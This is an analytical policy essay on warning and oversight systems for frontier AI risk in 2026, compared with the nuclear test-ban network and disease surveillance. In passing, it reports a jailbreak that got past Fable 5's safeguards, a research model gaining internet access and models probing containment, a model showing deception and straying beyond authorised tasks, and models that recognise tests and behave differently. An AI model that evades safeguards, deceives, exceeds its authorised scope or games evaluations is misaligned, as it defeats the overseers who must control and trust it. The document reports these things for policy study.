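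Anthropic controlled access to Mythos, so it could decide on the response itself without any legal power. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government, so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool (Mondaq's *License To Model*, 2026). This resembles the private disclosure of dangerous abilities that O'Brien and colleagues had proposed two years earlier, except that Anthropic, which found the abilities, also chose which defenders to tell.

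The federal government took about two months to respond formally. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI in May, but the White House pulled it after technology executives had arrived for the ceremony (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release. The version he signed on 2 June cut this to 30, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

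Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

- Agencies develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
- Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
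- The government and the developer together choose the partners who get early access.
- A clearinghouse led by the Treasury coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs.

The order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release. It covers only cyber abilities, so a model would not fall under the framework just because it could help make a biological weapon. The clearinghouse was due within 30 days and the framework by 1 August.

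### The withdrawal of 12 June

The government faced its first test before any of this was ready. On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions, Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners and Fable 5, which had much stronger protections against misuse, for the public. Someone close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times in advance and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The table combines Axios' account with the times in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and the later dates in its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

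| Date in June and July 2026 (Eastern Time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 June, night | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have found a way around Fable 5's protections |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an order barring all foreign nationals from both models |
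| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concern and the president agreed, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. The Commerce Department then issued the order, which covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality at login, so it cut off everyone.

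#### The legal power

The Commerce Department used export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department can confidentially notify a single company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The department's letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals from all countries. It also treated access to Fable 5 as an export, although users receive answers, not the model's weights or source code, and regulators had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

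The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review considers this argument a stretch, because the same rules don't count giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The journal calls the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain". A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

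#### Was it a false alarm?

Amazon's researchers had used a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its protections. Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the tests on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's reaction seemed far out of proportion to the report.

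David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also links the decision to concern about Chinese access. If the government had evidence of such access, it might have had a better reason to act than the jailbreak alone.

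On the public evidence, the jailbreak was a false alarm about what Fable 5 added to an attacker's abilities, but it did show that the protections failed to block something they were meant to block. Anthropic fixed this by training a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. The filter stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. That tradeoff is much less disruptive than a complete shutdown, and Anthropic could perhaps have accepted a cruder version of it on 12 June.

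The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from the people using it to repair software. Even the American organisations among them lost access for two weeks. Limiting the order to Fable 5 would have avoided this, and so would a quick comparison with older models before issuing it.

#### What the government got in return

The letter that lifted the controls cites Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on how to release future models, and disclose malicious use. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls.

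The effect on other companies was immediate. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The administration approved a wider release on 8 July, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) recounts. No public evidence pointed to a flaw in GPT-5.6's protections, so the government seems to have treated the model's capability alone as the warning.

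### OpenAI pauses its own work

OpenAI's decisions later in the year concerned models it had not yet released. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. On 20 September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and it resumed work on 1 October.

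In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually look for ways out of the containment. Once someone orders a job halted, a central system can stop the model's output within 35 seconds. This makes the last step of the lead-time condition very short, but someone still has to notice the problem and decide to give the order.

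On 28 September news came out that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

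In each case OpenAI both interpreted the signal and chose the response, using only its control over its own computers and products. The pauses are some evidence that a company will act on a warning even when doing so costs it money. They are weaker evidence that it would do so under closer competition, or if the problem took six months to fix. Outsiders also cannot judge whether 11 days was long enough.

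### Agreeing on the response beforehand

In February 2020 governments had strong evidence, and most of them acted too late. In June 2026 the American government took about a day to act, on evidence that looks weak from what is public. Officials had no agreed response in either case, so they had to argue about what the signal meant and what to do about it at the same time. Several proposals try to settle in advance what governments should do.

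#### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take a particular step if its model can do something dangerous. AI companies' safety frameworks consist largely of these commitments, with capability thresholds as the "if" and stronger protections as the "then". A commitment saves time only if both halves are specific. A developer that promises "If a jailbreak is serious, we will respond appropriately" must still decide, once a jailbreak happens, whether it is serious and how to respond.

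For jailbreaks, the industry had no shared idea of "serious". After the June shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria, and the last column applies them to Amazon's jailbreak as a rough illustration, from 0 (low) to 3 (high):

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | 0: older models could do the same |
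| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it works for | 1: it found flaws and wrote one demonstration |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort an attack takes | 2: the prompting was simple, but a demonstration is not yet an attack |
| Discoverability | How easily others could find the method | 3: it amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws |

The result depends on whether the scores are added or multiplied. Adding them gives 6 out of 12, which sounds moderately serious. Multiplying them gives zero, which seems more accurate, because an easy and well-known method that gives attackers nothing new is not much of a threat. Companies and governments would also need to agree on how to combine the scores, or each side could interpret the same scores differently.

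Anthropic proposes to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak, such as one that someone is using to cripple a power grid. But the developer would still be responsible for confirming the jailbreak. The argument in June was about that confirmation, so an if-then rule would have helped more if it had also named an independent tester and a deadline for the test.

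#### A fusion centre

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls the June events a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went. It proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent body where officials and company staff with security clearances would share and analyse classified information. Companies would learn what hostile groups are trying to do, and could design their tests and filters accordingly. Intelligence agencies would learn about suspicious behaviour by the companies' users.

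Her main concern is biology. Cyberattacks are common, and defenders already have organisations that share information about them. Attempts to make biological weapons are rare and highly secret, so a company may not know which of its users' questions resemble a real plot. A system designed after Mythos for cyber threats would not fill that gap.

A fusion centre might have helped in June. If officials did suspect Chinese access, they could have shown the evidence to cleared staff at Anthropic, whereas the actual order contained no details of the threat. But Hersman's centre would mainly supply shared facts, and somebody else would still have to decide whether to restrict a model. Companies may also hesitate to share information with a government that recently used a competitor's or customer's report to shut down a product.

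#### China's emergency planning

China has added AI to its general disaster response system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued a response guide for generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and sets out what companies should do in four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) finds that the country's rules still deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security problems.

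They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make developers commit in advance to protections for each level of capability. This would fill in the first two phases. A voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI already has "yellow lines", which trigger more oversight, and "red lines", which can halt further development or release.

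An existing emergency system has advantages, because officials know their roles and have practised them on floods and epidemics. But the experience of COVID-19 in 2020 is a reason to be cautious about any country's written plan. Hospitals and rescue teams are also of limited use against an AI model that is attacking computer networks, so the response phase will need quite different people and equipment.

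#### Shared plans

Even good individual plans can clash. Suppose somebody steals a model and runs it on rented servers. The developer plans to ask cloud companies to find and stop it. The cloud companies plan to wait for a court order, and the government plans to ask the developer for technical advice before it goes to court. If they all follow their plans, the model keeps running.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry of response plans. A public authority would write a set of scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what money and staff they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and run drills. Companies could post a bond that they would forfeit if a trigger occurred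 and they failed to act.

The argument draws on experiments in which a group must together contribute enough to avoid a disaster. When the players do not know how much is enough, cooperation collapses because each expects the others to give too little. Knowing the others' plans might restore some confidence. But the experiments concern climate risks, and AI companies compete with each other in ways the players did not.

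Companies have reasons to resist precise plans, which reduce their room to negotiate with regulators and rivals. A trigger set too low could also force them to stop work unnecessarily. A company that stops bears the costs, while everybody shares the benefit. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with government contracts or access to public computing power. This would probably attract smaller developers more than the largest ones, which matter most.

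### Objections to government intervention

Hardly anyone in this debate argues that governments should have no power to restrict a dangerous model. Anthropic itself said in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Critics object mainly to how the American government has used its power.

#### Arbitrary power

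The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the June order may have been legitimate, but fears what an administration could do with the same power. Officials help choose the "trusted partners" who get a model early. With no public rules, they could give one political party's organisation access before an election and deny it to the other's, or approve one company's model while holding back a competitor's. The government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in March, so outsiders could not tell whether the June order was about security, retaliation or both.

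The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes limits that Congress could write into law. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would have to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to the relevant committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

The time limits seem sensible, since the 19-day June order would have fit within them. The requirement to show *ongoing* harm is harder to justify, because it would rule out acting on a severe capability before anyone has used it, when a warning is most useful. A better standard might allow a short suspension on strong evidence of a capability and require evidence of harm for a longer one.

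#### Secrecy

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but points out that export rules have long combined public thresholds with classified methods. For example, the government published the key length at which its encryption controls applied, so companies could work out their obligations themselves.

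The government has a good reason to keep some of the benchmarks secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them or refuse to answer. That reason doesn't apply to the threshold for a review. The government could publish a description of the abilities that trigger a review while keeping the test itself classified. This would give away little and would let outsiders check whether it applies the same standard to every company.

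#### Delay

OpenAI complied with the request to hold back GPT-5.6, but said this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Delay can also hurt security, because defenders need the best models to find flaws before attackers do.

A 30-day review is fairly short compared with the lead of American models. Mantell and Stewart, cited earlier, estimate that the best models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by six or seven months on cybersecurity. A full review would use up about 15% of that lead, and less if it overlapped with the developer's own tests. The delay would probably hurt a small company more, since it may be unable to afford a month without revenue from a finished model. The International Center for Law & Economics'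 *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) similarly warned on the day of the order that the review could favour established companies.

#### Licensing in all but name

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the national security law publication Lawfare, describes the result as a de facto licensing system. The system developed in stages. The order called for companies to volunteer, the June shutdown showed what could happen to a company that resisted a request, and OpenAI then waited for permission to release GPT-5.6. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on 26 June, although its position is much friendlier to the technology industry.

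The description seems accurate, but the system lacks several features of ordinary licensing, such as published criteria, a decision deadline and a way to appeal. It also lacks a firm legal basis. According to Just Security, the president could not lawfully have made approval mandatory without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Companies comply partly because a lawsuit would take far longer than they can delay a release.

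A formal licence could give developers more protection than the voluntary framework, but would be harder to remove if it proved useless. Conner reports that, as of October, the public did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether a company that joined could still share its models with other governments.

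## Who runs a warning system and how it is kept going

Governments act on a warning only if they trust the people who give it, and somebody has to keep paying for the sensors through years when nothing happens. The network that monitors for nuclear tests has lasted three decades without a treaty in force. Canada's outbreak monitoring network, once a world leader, had almost stopped sending alerts by the time COVID-19 appeared.

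### Building a network before the treaty

In 1958 Soviet, American and other experts met in Geneva to study how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land, but nobody built them. Console (2025) recounts in *The GSE Story* that after another meeting of experts in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that one-off meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a standing group with a clear mandate from governments.

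The disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts, to which Console belonged, on 22 July 1976, and the group met regularly for the next 20 years. Its early participants came from both Cold War blocs and included the United States, the Soviet Union, both German states, India and Pakistan. The group's task was to specify a network of seismic stations and the communication links and data centres it would need. Members did not have to agree on whether to ban nuclear tests, which presumably helped them keep meeting when relations between their governments were at their worst.

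The group planned to exchange two kinds of data. For every signal, a station would report a few measurements, such as the arrival time and amplitude, which were short enough to send by telex over the weather services' network. It would send the full recording only if somebody asked for it. Three large trials tested and extended this plan:

| Trial | What participants exchanged | Where they analysed it |
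|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Mainly the short measurements | Up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1991 | Measurements and full recordings, over faster links | The same centres |
| 1995–2000 | Data from more than 200 facilities, in time including underwater sound, infrasound and radioactivity | One prototype centre in Arlington |

Most of the signals came from natural earthquakes, so a government could take part without revealing much about its weapons. More than 50 countries joined the third trial, which began the year before the treaty opened for signature. The negotiators could therefore base the treaty's network on an existing system. The group's 1994 plan had 58 primary and 93 auxiliary seismic stations, and the treaty lists 50 and 120. The Arlington centre later gave its software to Vienna, and many of the group's members went to work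 on the new system.

The end of the Cold War probably did more than any trial to make the treaty possible. But because of the trials, governments did not have to spend another decade working out how to monitor a ban when they finally wanted one.

### Working without a treaty in force

The treaty will take effect 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. Nine ratifications are still missing: those of China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have signed the treaty, and those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty takes effect, a Preparatory Commission of all the signatory states runs the network provisionally. The commission had 187 members at the end of 2025, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

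All of these states have what the CTBTO calls "open, equal, timely and convenient access" to the monitoring data, so a state that accuses another of testing cannot keep the network's evidence to itself. In 2026, when the United States cited a signal from the Makanchi station as evidence of a Chinese test, China had access to the same recording, and Norwegian seismologists could assess it independently.

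Equal access to the data does little for a government that has no one who can read a seismogram. Since 2022 the CTBTO has helped 17 states set up or revive a national data centre, and it gives them software and training. Outside researchers can get only some of the data, free of charge under a contract, and only 60 people in 13 countries were doing so at the end of 2025.

The provisional arrangement has two serious weaknesses. The first is that no state can request an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force, so nobody can send inspectors to Lop Nor. The CTBTO still trains inspectors, and in 2025 it had 96 trainees and another 140 people on its roster. It was also preparing a large field exercise in Namibia for 2026, its first since 2014.

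The network also depends on the goodwill of the 89 countries that host its facilities. In August 2019 several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data within days of a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending such data was voluntary. Stations in other countries kept working, so Russia could not shut down the whole network, but data from the Russian stations was missing when it would have been most interesting.

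### Paying for the quiet years

The network has not detected a declared nuclear test since 2017. Finance ministries may reasonably question the value of funding it. The long gap is also a problem for the engineers, because a sensor used only to detect one rare event can fail without anyone noticing.

Tsunami warning helps with both. The CTBTO has supplied data to tsunami warning centres since March 2005, three months after the Indian Ocean tsunami killed more than 200,000 people. About 160 stations now contribute. By the end of 2025, 23 centres in 22 countries had signed agreements to receive the data, including those in Indonesia, Japan, Russia and the United States. A coastal country that is little worried about nuclear tests still benefits from the network every year, and its seismologists will complain if a station stops sending data. BioWatch, the American programme that tests the air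 for biological agents, has no comparable everyday use.

The network is short of money despite its civil uses. The CTBTO had a budget of $139.3 million in 2025, and its members froze it for 2026 and 2027. If prices rise by 3% a year, that budget will buy about 6% less in 2027 than it did in 2025. By the end of 2025 members had paid about 84% of that year's contributions, compared with about 94% a year earlier. The unpaid 16% comes to about $22 million on a budget of that size.

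The CTBTO's equipment is getting old. In 2025 it worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate major equipment, and made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were at risk of failing. It has kept much of its equipment running beyond the planned lifetime, but warns that it cannot do so indefinitely. States agreed to give up $9.9 million of an earlier cash surplus to help, but this is one-time funding.

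Each host country must pay to maintain its own auxiliary seismic stations, and many developing countries struggle to do so. These stations delivered a smaller share of their data in 2024 than any other type. Two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan came back into operation in 2025, when the European Union and several governments were helping to pay for such repairs. Leaving upkeep to the host saves the organisation money, but when a poor country cannot afford a new sensor, everyone loses the data.

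### How Canada's alerts dried up

The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), part of the Public Health Agency of Canada, searches the world's news for signs of outbreaks. Software collects about 7,000 articles a day and discards half of them, and a small team of analysts reads the rest. When an article looks important, the analysts can email an alert with a link to it. These alerts went to 982 people in late 2020, more than half of them outside Canada.

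Khalil and Lemkay (2020), in *GPHIN stats and alerts*, circulated the yearly counts within the Canadian government. The table averages some of them:

| Period | Alerts per year |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 877 |
| 2010–2014 | 114 |
| 2015–2018 | 37 |
| 2019 | 1 |

The External Review Panel's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021) gives 887 for 2009. This is probably a misprint for 877, the number needed for the yearly figures to add up to the total in the government's table.

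GPHIN's alerts fell from 877 in 2009 to 21 in 2018, though the H1N1 flu pandemic had inflated the 2009 figure. A later gap of more than 14 months is harder to excuse. GPHIN sent an alert on 24 May 2019 about a strange disease that had killed two people in Kagadi, Uganda, and did not send another until 6 August 2020, by which time COVID-19 had spread across the world.

#### Causes

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2021) found that the agency began requiring senior managers to approve alerts in 2018, and that the number of alerts then fell from 21 to one. The agency said it wanted to ensure appropriate awareness of emerging issues. It did not tell recipients about the change. The new requirement can explain this drop, but alerts had already become much rarer before 2018.

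The External Review Panel found no written record of who had ordered the change or why. Some of the managers directly above GPHIN could not say what the alerts were for or who received them. The panel also heard that some senior leaders feared people in other countries would take an alert for the Canadian government's official position. That is a real risk when a government department runs a warning system. ProMED belongs to a non-profit society, so it can publish a rumour without appearing to speak for a government.

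The *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (Bloodworth, Breton and Gully, 2021) describes a unit that had become marginal within its own agency, with no clear mandate and only a weak connection to the teams that assessed risks. The agency had left the post of chief health surveillance officer vacant since 2017. GPHIN had no budget of its own, so officials had to go through the accounts by hand to estimate what it had cost.

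By those estimates, GPHIN's spending rose from about C$2.3 million in 2009–10 to C$2.8 million in 2019–20, although inflation took up much of the increase. Over the same period, its staff fell from the equivalent of 15.1 full-time posts to 10.9. The agency also spent C$7.9 million to renew the software while it was losing analysts, who decided what deserved an alert.

Outside assessors missed the problem. In 2018 international evaluators gave Canada the highest possible score for disease surveillance and called GPHIN the cornerstone of the country's early warning. They were assessing capacity, which GPHIN still had, but a count of its alerts would have revealed the problem. Subscribers abroad could not tell whether they were receiving no alerts because there was nothing to report or because a manager in Ottawa had to approve every message.

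#### Did it matter for COVID-19?

Health Canada's *Question Period Note* (2021), which prepared the health minister for questions in parliament, argues that the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) did its main job by warning Canadian officials. An analyst spotted news of the Wuhan outbreak at 10:30 p.m. on 30 December 2019, and GPHIN included it in its report to Canadian officials the next morning. By 1 January, leaders of the Public Health Agency of Canada were informing other departments. The department adds that an alert would not have made Canada's response faster, and that foreign experts already knew about the outbreak from other sources.

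The timeline supports most of this. The External Review Panel saw no sign that GPHIN could have found the outbreak earlier, and ProMED and a private company, BlueDot, detected it on the same day. But subscribers abroad received only alerts, and GPHIN did not issue one, so they got no direct warning from it. The missing warning did little harm because other systems were monitoring the same news. A similar gap could do much more harm in an outbreak that only GPHIN's analysts notice, perhaps because the first report is in Farsi or Portuguese.

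The Office of the Auditor General of Canada was less satisfied. Under the agency's own criteria, it should have issued an alert for any unusual event that could spread or have a serious impact. The agency's officials said the analysts never proposed one for COVID-19. Managers therefore did not block that alert, but analysts who have seen only one issued all year may well stop proposing them.

The bigger failure was in how the agency assessed the risk after the warning, and more alerts would not have corrected it. The agency assessed the risk five times between January and mid-March 2020, using a method that did not consider how likely a pandemic was. It rated the risk as low until 16 March, when Canada already had 401 confirmed cases.

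### WHO loses its largest funder

When a national system declines, WHO loses information too. In 2021 GPHIN supplied about 20% of the material in EIOS, WHO's system for scanning public sources. WHO has since suffered a much larger loss of its own.

President Trump gave notice on 20 January 2025 that the United States would leave WHO, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The United States had been WHO's largest funder, providing about 18% of its money. In May 2025 the remaining members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, 21% less than WHO had first proposed. They also agreed to raise their compulsory contributions by 20%. WHO still planned to cut more than 2,000 jobs, nearly a quarter of its workforce, by mid-2026.

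Compulsory contributions cover only a small part of WHO's spending. Most of the rest comes from voluntary contributions, which donors often tie to particular diseases or projects. Donors may be glad to pay for a polio campaign, but few offer to pay for staff to check rumours of outbreaks during years when nothing happens. The increase in compulsory contributions should make WHO's finances steadier, though it is far too small to replace the American money.

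The withdrawal also affected the flow of information. In January 2025, a year before the formal departure, the US government told its health officials to stop working with WHO. These officials include many of the world's most experienced outbreak investigators.

In February 2026 WHO warned that governments were moving money from health to defence and putting at risk the systems they had built during the COVID-19 pandemic. There had been progress, including more than $1.2 billion in grants from the Pandemic Fund, which WHO and the World Bank set up to help countries improve their surveillance, laboratories and training. Three months later, in the middle of a reorganisation, WHO was dealing with a large Ebola epidemic in Ituri. Nobody has measured how much difference the job cuts made there.

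### Who watches AI

AI monitoring has no equivalent of the test-ban network. A few government offices and private groups test frontier models, and their powers differ widely. The staffing and budget figures in the table are from 2024 and 2025.

| Body | Who runs it | Access to models | Legal power | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US Commerce Department | Voluntary agreements with developers | None of its own | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 |
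| AI Security Institute | UK science and technology department | Voluntary agreements, often before release | None | Over 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year |
| AI Office | European Commission | Can demand documents and access to a model | Fines; orders to restrict or withdraw a model | Over 125 staff; about €9 million for outside evaluators |
| METR | Independent American non-profit | Whatever each company agrees to | None | Donations, including about $17 million pledged in 2024 |

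CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on assessing foreign AI systems and on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its 2024 allocation was about 7% of what the test-ban organisation spends in a year. Britain's institute also dropped "Safety" from its name in 2025, replacing it with "Security".

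Ministers and officials created both bodies without a dedicated law. That let them start work within months, but a later government can redirect or shrink them just as easily. GPHIN was in a similar position, as a small unit in a larger department whose managers did not always know its purpose.

#### Testing by consent

Three of the four bodies can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. Companies have agreed fairly often. They get free expert testing, and a good result reassures customers and regulators. The British institute has also shown that it will publish bad news, as it did after Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of its tests.

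A company that grants access can usually set conditions. METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic's redactions still prevented it from publishing everything it learned inside the company in November 2026. A country that hosts a seismic station can cut off the data, as Russia seems to have done in 2019, but everybody can see the gap. When an AI company declines a test or limits its scope, outsiders may never hear about it.

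CAISI belongs to the department that ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, so companies now have equally strong reasons to cooperate with CAISI and to be careful about what they tell it. American pilots report their mistakes to NASA because they had a similar worry about their regulator. Britain's institute has no power to punish a developer, which may make frank conversations easier.

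#### Europe's legal powers

The European AI Office depends least on the consent of those it monitors. Under the AI Act, it can require a developer to provide information and can evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. A panel of independent scientists can send it a "qualified alert" if they suspect a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the European market. There is little experience so far of how the Commission will use these powers.

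The rules apply to models that developers put on the European market. It is less clear whether they also cover a model that an American company uses only internally, and the most capable models are often used this way for months.

The office also needs people who know how to test a frontier model. Such people are scarce, so it hired METR, Epoch AI and EquiStamp. That was sensible, but METR also evaluates models at the invitation of the companies that the office regulates. If the same few groups do the testing for companies and governments, both may get reassuring results that miss the same problem. Companies might also become less open with METR if they think its staff could later examine them on a regulator's behalf.

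### Two calls for international oversight

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

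The promise to share alerts could become useful if the signatories agree on who receives them and how quickly. The phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide whether to let testers in, roughly as before. It matters even more that neither of the two countries that build most frontier models has signed the Paris Call. The Group of Scientific Experts could test a global network because both superpowers took part.

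Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. The deadline is very ambitious compared with the pace of work on the nuclear test ban. The Group of Scientific Experts took 20 months to produce its first full report and eight years to reach its first large trial, even though its members already agreed on how to measure an earthquake. A year might be enough to appoint a similar group for AI and give it a mandate.

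## How AI differs from bombs and germs as a thing to monitor

Many people who want international oversight of AI see the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland proposed a body that would set standards, help with verification and bring countries together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). Twenty-two states signed the declaration, but the United States, China, Britain and France did not (DCNews, *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*).

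The table compares nuclear weapons, outbreaks and AI on six properties that affect how well a warning system can work.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Disease outbreaks | Severe AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical signature | Strong: seismic waves, radioactive gas, material that inspectors can weigh | Moderate: illness and genetic material, both easy to misread | Chips and power use are visible, but the ability is not |
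| Known base rate | Known for tests, unknown for nuclear war | Fairly good for outbreaks, poor for pandemics | None |
| Agreed definition of the event | Mostly: an explosion, or 8 kg of missing plutonium | Partly: experts still have to judge what counts as an emergency | No: companies use words such as "significantly" |
| Who owns the place where it happens | Mostly governments | Nobody in particular: homes, farms, clinics, markets | Private companies, then anyone with a copy |
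| How fast the danger changes | Over years or decades | Cases can double in days | Abilities can double in months |
| Whether it can adapt to being watched | The material can't, but a state hiding it can | Viruses evolve, though not because anyone is watching; people may hide cases | Yes: a model can recognise a test and behave differently |

The last property may cause the most trouble. Testers with full access to an AI model can still get the wrong answer, whereas inspectors with access to plutonium can weigh it reliably.

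*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that a nuclear inspector need not be as capable as what he inspects, whereas someone checking an AI model's capability must be as capable as the model. This is somewhat overstated. A test can show that a model broke into a practice network even if none of the testers could have done it. Testers' own limits become a problem when they want to conclude that a model *cannot* do something, because they need to know what its best attempt would look like.

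Ownership matters because treaties bind governments, and in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine learning models while governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero (2024) in *AI and the A-bomb*. They also argue that nuclear technology has clear lines between peaceful and military use, while the same AI system could help scientists design a drug and terrorists make a toxin. The nuclear line is blurrier than they suggest, since Japan built its Rokkasho plant to extract plutonium for civilian use, and plutonium can also be used in weapons. Still, highly enriched uranium found where there should be none is much easier for an inspector to interpret than an AI model that is good at chemistry.

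### An IAEA for AI

Several academics, companies and political leaders proposed an IAEA for AI in 2023, mostly without much detail. Belfield (2024) gives a more detailed proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. His agency would set safety standards, monitor whether countries and companies met them, and help spread the benefits of AI. National testing institutes would start by sharing results and agreeing on methods. The agency would later check compliance, first remotely and eventually by visiting data centres. Countries without certified regulation could not import the most advanced chips.

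Belfield points out that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods that the main group of nuclear exporters controls has six to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

*UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) points out that the United Nations has produced a lot of work on how countries should use AI but has no technical staff where companies build it. Britain and the United States test frontier models before release, and Accascina asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance. In June 2026 the White House alone decided who could use Mythos 5, although the model's effects reach far beyond the United States. Accascina overlooks the European AI Office, which has its own powers to examine models, but most countries have nothing comparable.

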